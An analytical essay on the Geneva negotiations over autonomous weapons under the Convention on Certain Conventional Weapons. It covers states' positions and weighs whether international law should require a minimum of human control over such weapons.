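States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The chair of the treaty's expert group has circulated a draft known as the "rolling text". Versions from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. States would achieve this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the scale of the operation. These limits resemble those in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, although American diplomats have long preferred "judgment" to "control". The wording is still under negotiation.

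On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations. According to Jurist, the states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as the most the consensus rule allowed, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules.

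Russia argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Austria disagrees with both and belongs to a group of seven states, including Belgium and Ireland, that led the push for a binding protocol. States that support a protocol argue that existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

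China's position is harder to classify. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all five features, a drone with a working abort command would not count as unacceptable, however rarely anyone used the command. China could then support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, which campaigns for a treaty, listed China in 2023 among the states that had consistently resisted negotiating a treaty.

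Austria and Russia disagree mainly about whether new law is needed, while China's position depends on how a treaty would define the weapons. A treaty that bans only the weapons in China's category might attract wide support but change very little. Real limits on the area and duration of use would do more to reduce harm, but probably have less chance of consensus.

### Should the law require a minimum of human involvement?

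Supporters of a legal minimum of human control argue that a person who can refuse or halt attacks may prevent many deaths caused by error. Yet the experiments on automation bias and the accounts of Lavender suggest that someone could satisfy a rule requiring only "approval" by pressing a button. To be of much use, the rule would have to ensure that the person had enough time and a source of information other than the software's output.

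The risk of escalation is a better reason to prefer a treaty to national policy, because it depends on both sides' software. The United States could keep its own drones under close control and still face an opponent whose drones fire back several times for every mistaken shot. A binding limit on both sides would address that risk. Directive 3000.09 cannot, because it applies only to US forces.

Supporters also want someone to be answerable when an attack goes wrong. A court can ask an officer why he approved a strike, which it can't usefully do with a neural network. Human involvement makes accountability possible but doesn't guarantee it. Pentagon officials say people approve every strike, yet in November the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into Minab. A legal minimum for human involvement would need to include a duty to keep records and investigate, or the human decision would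 be as hard to examine as the machine's.

Opponents point first to missile defence. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that dozens of armed forces already use automated defences and that their use is broadly accepted. A crew that had to approve each shot against a massed attack might lose the ship. A treaty could exempt defensive weapons, much as Directive 3000.09 exempts them from senior review. But the exemption would cover systems like the Patriot, which has killed friendly airmen, so the exemption would still need limits on when crews may use automatic modes.

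Attacks raise a similar problem when a drone loses contact with its operator. If the drone must then stop, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. Such a rule would put Ukraine or Russia at a serious disadvantage. Preset limits on targets, area and duration would hinder them less, because the drone can continue without a link. These limits protect civilians only if people choose them well and the drone can determine its location.

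People also make mistakes, as the Vincennes crew did, and human review can make an accurate system worse. This is a strong argument against requiring human approval in every case, but a much weaker one against requiring people to set limits beforehand or keeping an abort command that they rarely use.

These three objections are therefore strongest against a strict form of the rule, which requires a person to approve every attack. A rule that sets limits and requires a means of stopping the weapon wherever a link exists would withstand them fairly well. It would not have prevented the Minab strike or the Vincennes accident, because people approved both attacks, but it could reduce the number of attacks that follow an undetected fault.

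Either form raises the fear of giving rivals an advantage. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior American military leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The June memorandum also accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. Compliance would be hard to check because outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone chose its own target, so a state that obeyed the treaty might not discover an opponent's violation until they were at war.

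Still, the United States already requires limits on time and area without asking for anything in return. A treaty with the same limits would add little to its burden as long as the new version of the directive keeps them, and might restrain at least some of its rivals. Much of the American case against binding rules therefore depends on whether the Pentagon wants the freedom to drop limits it now accepts. Records of how each weapon selected its targets, like those the Senate committee proposes, would let investigators check compliance after an incident, but it would be much harder to persuade a rival to open such records to foreigners.
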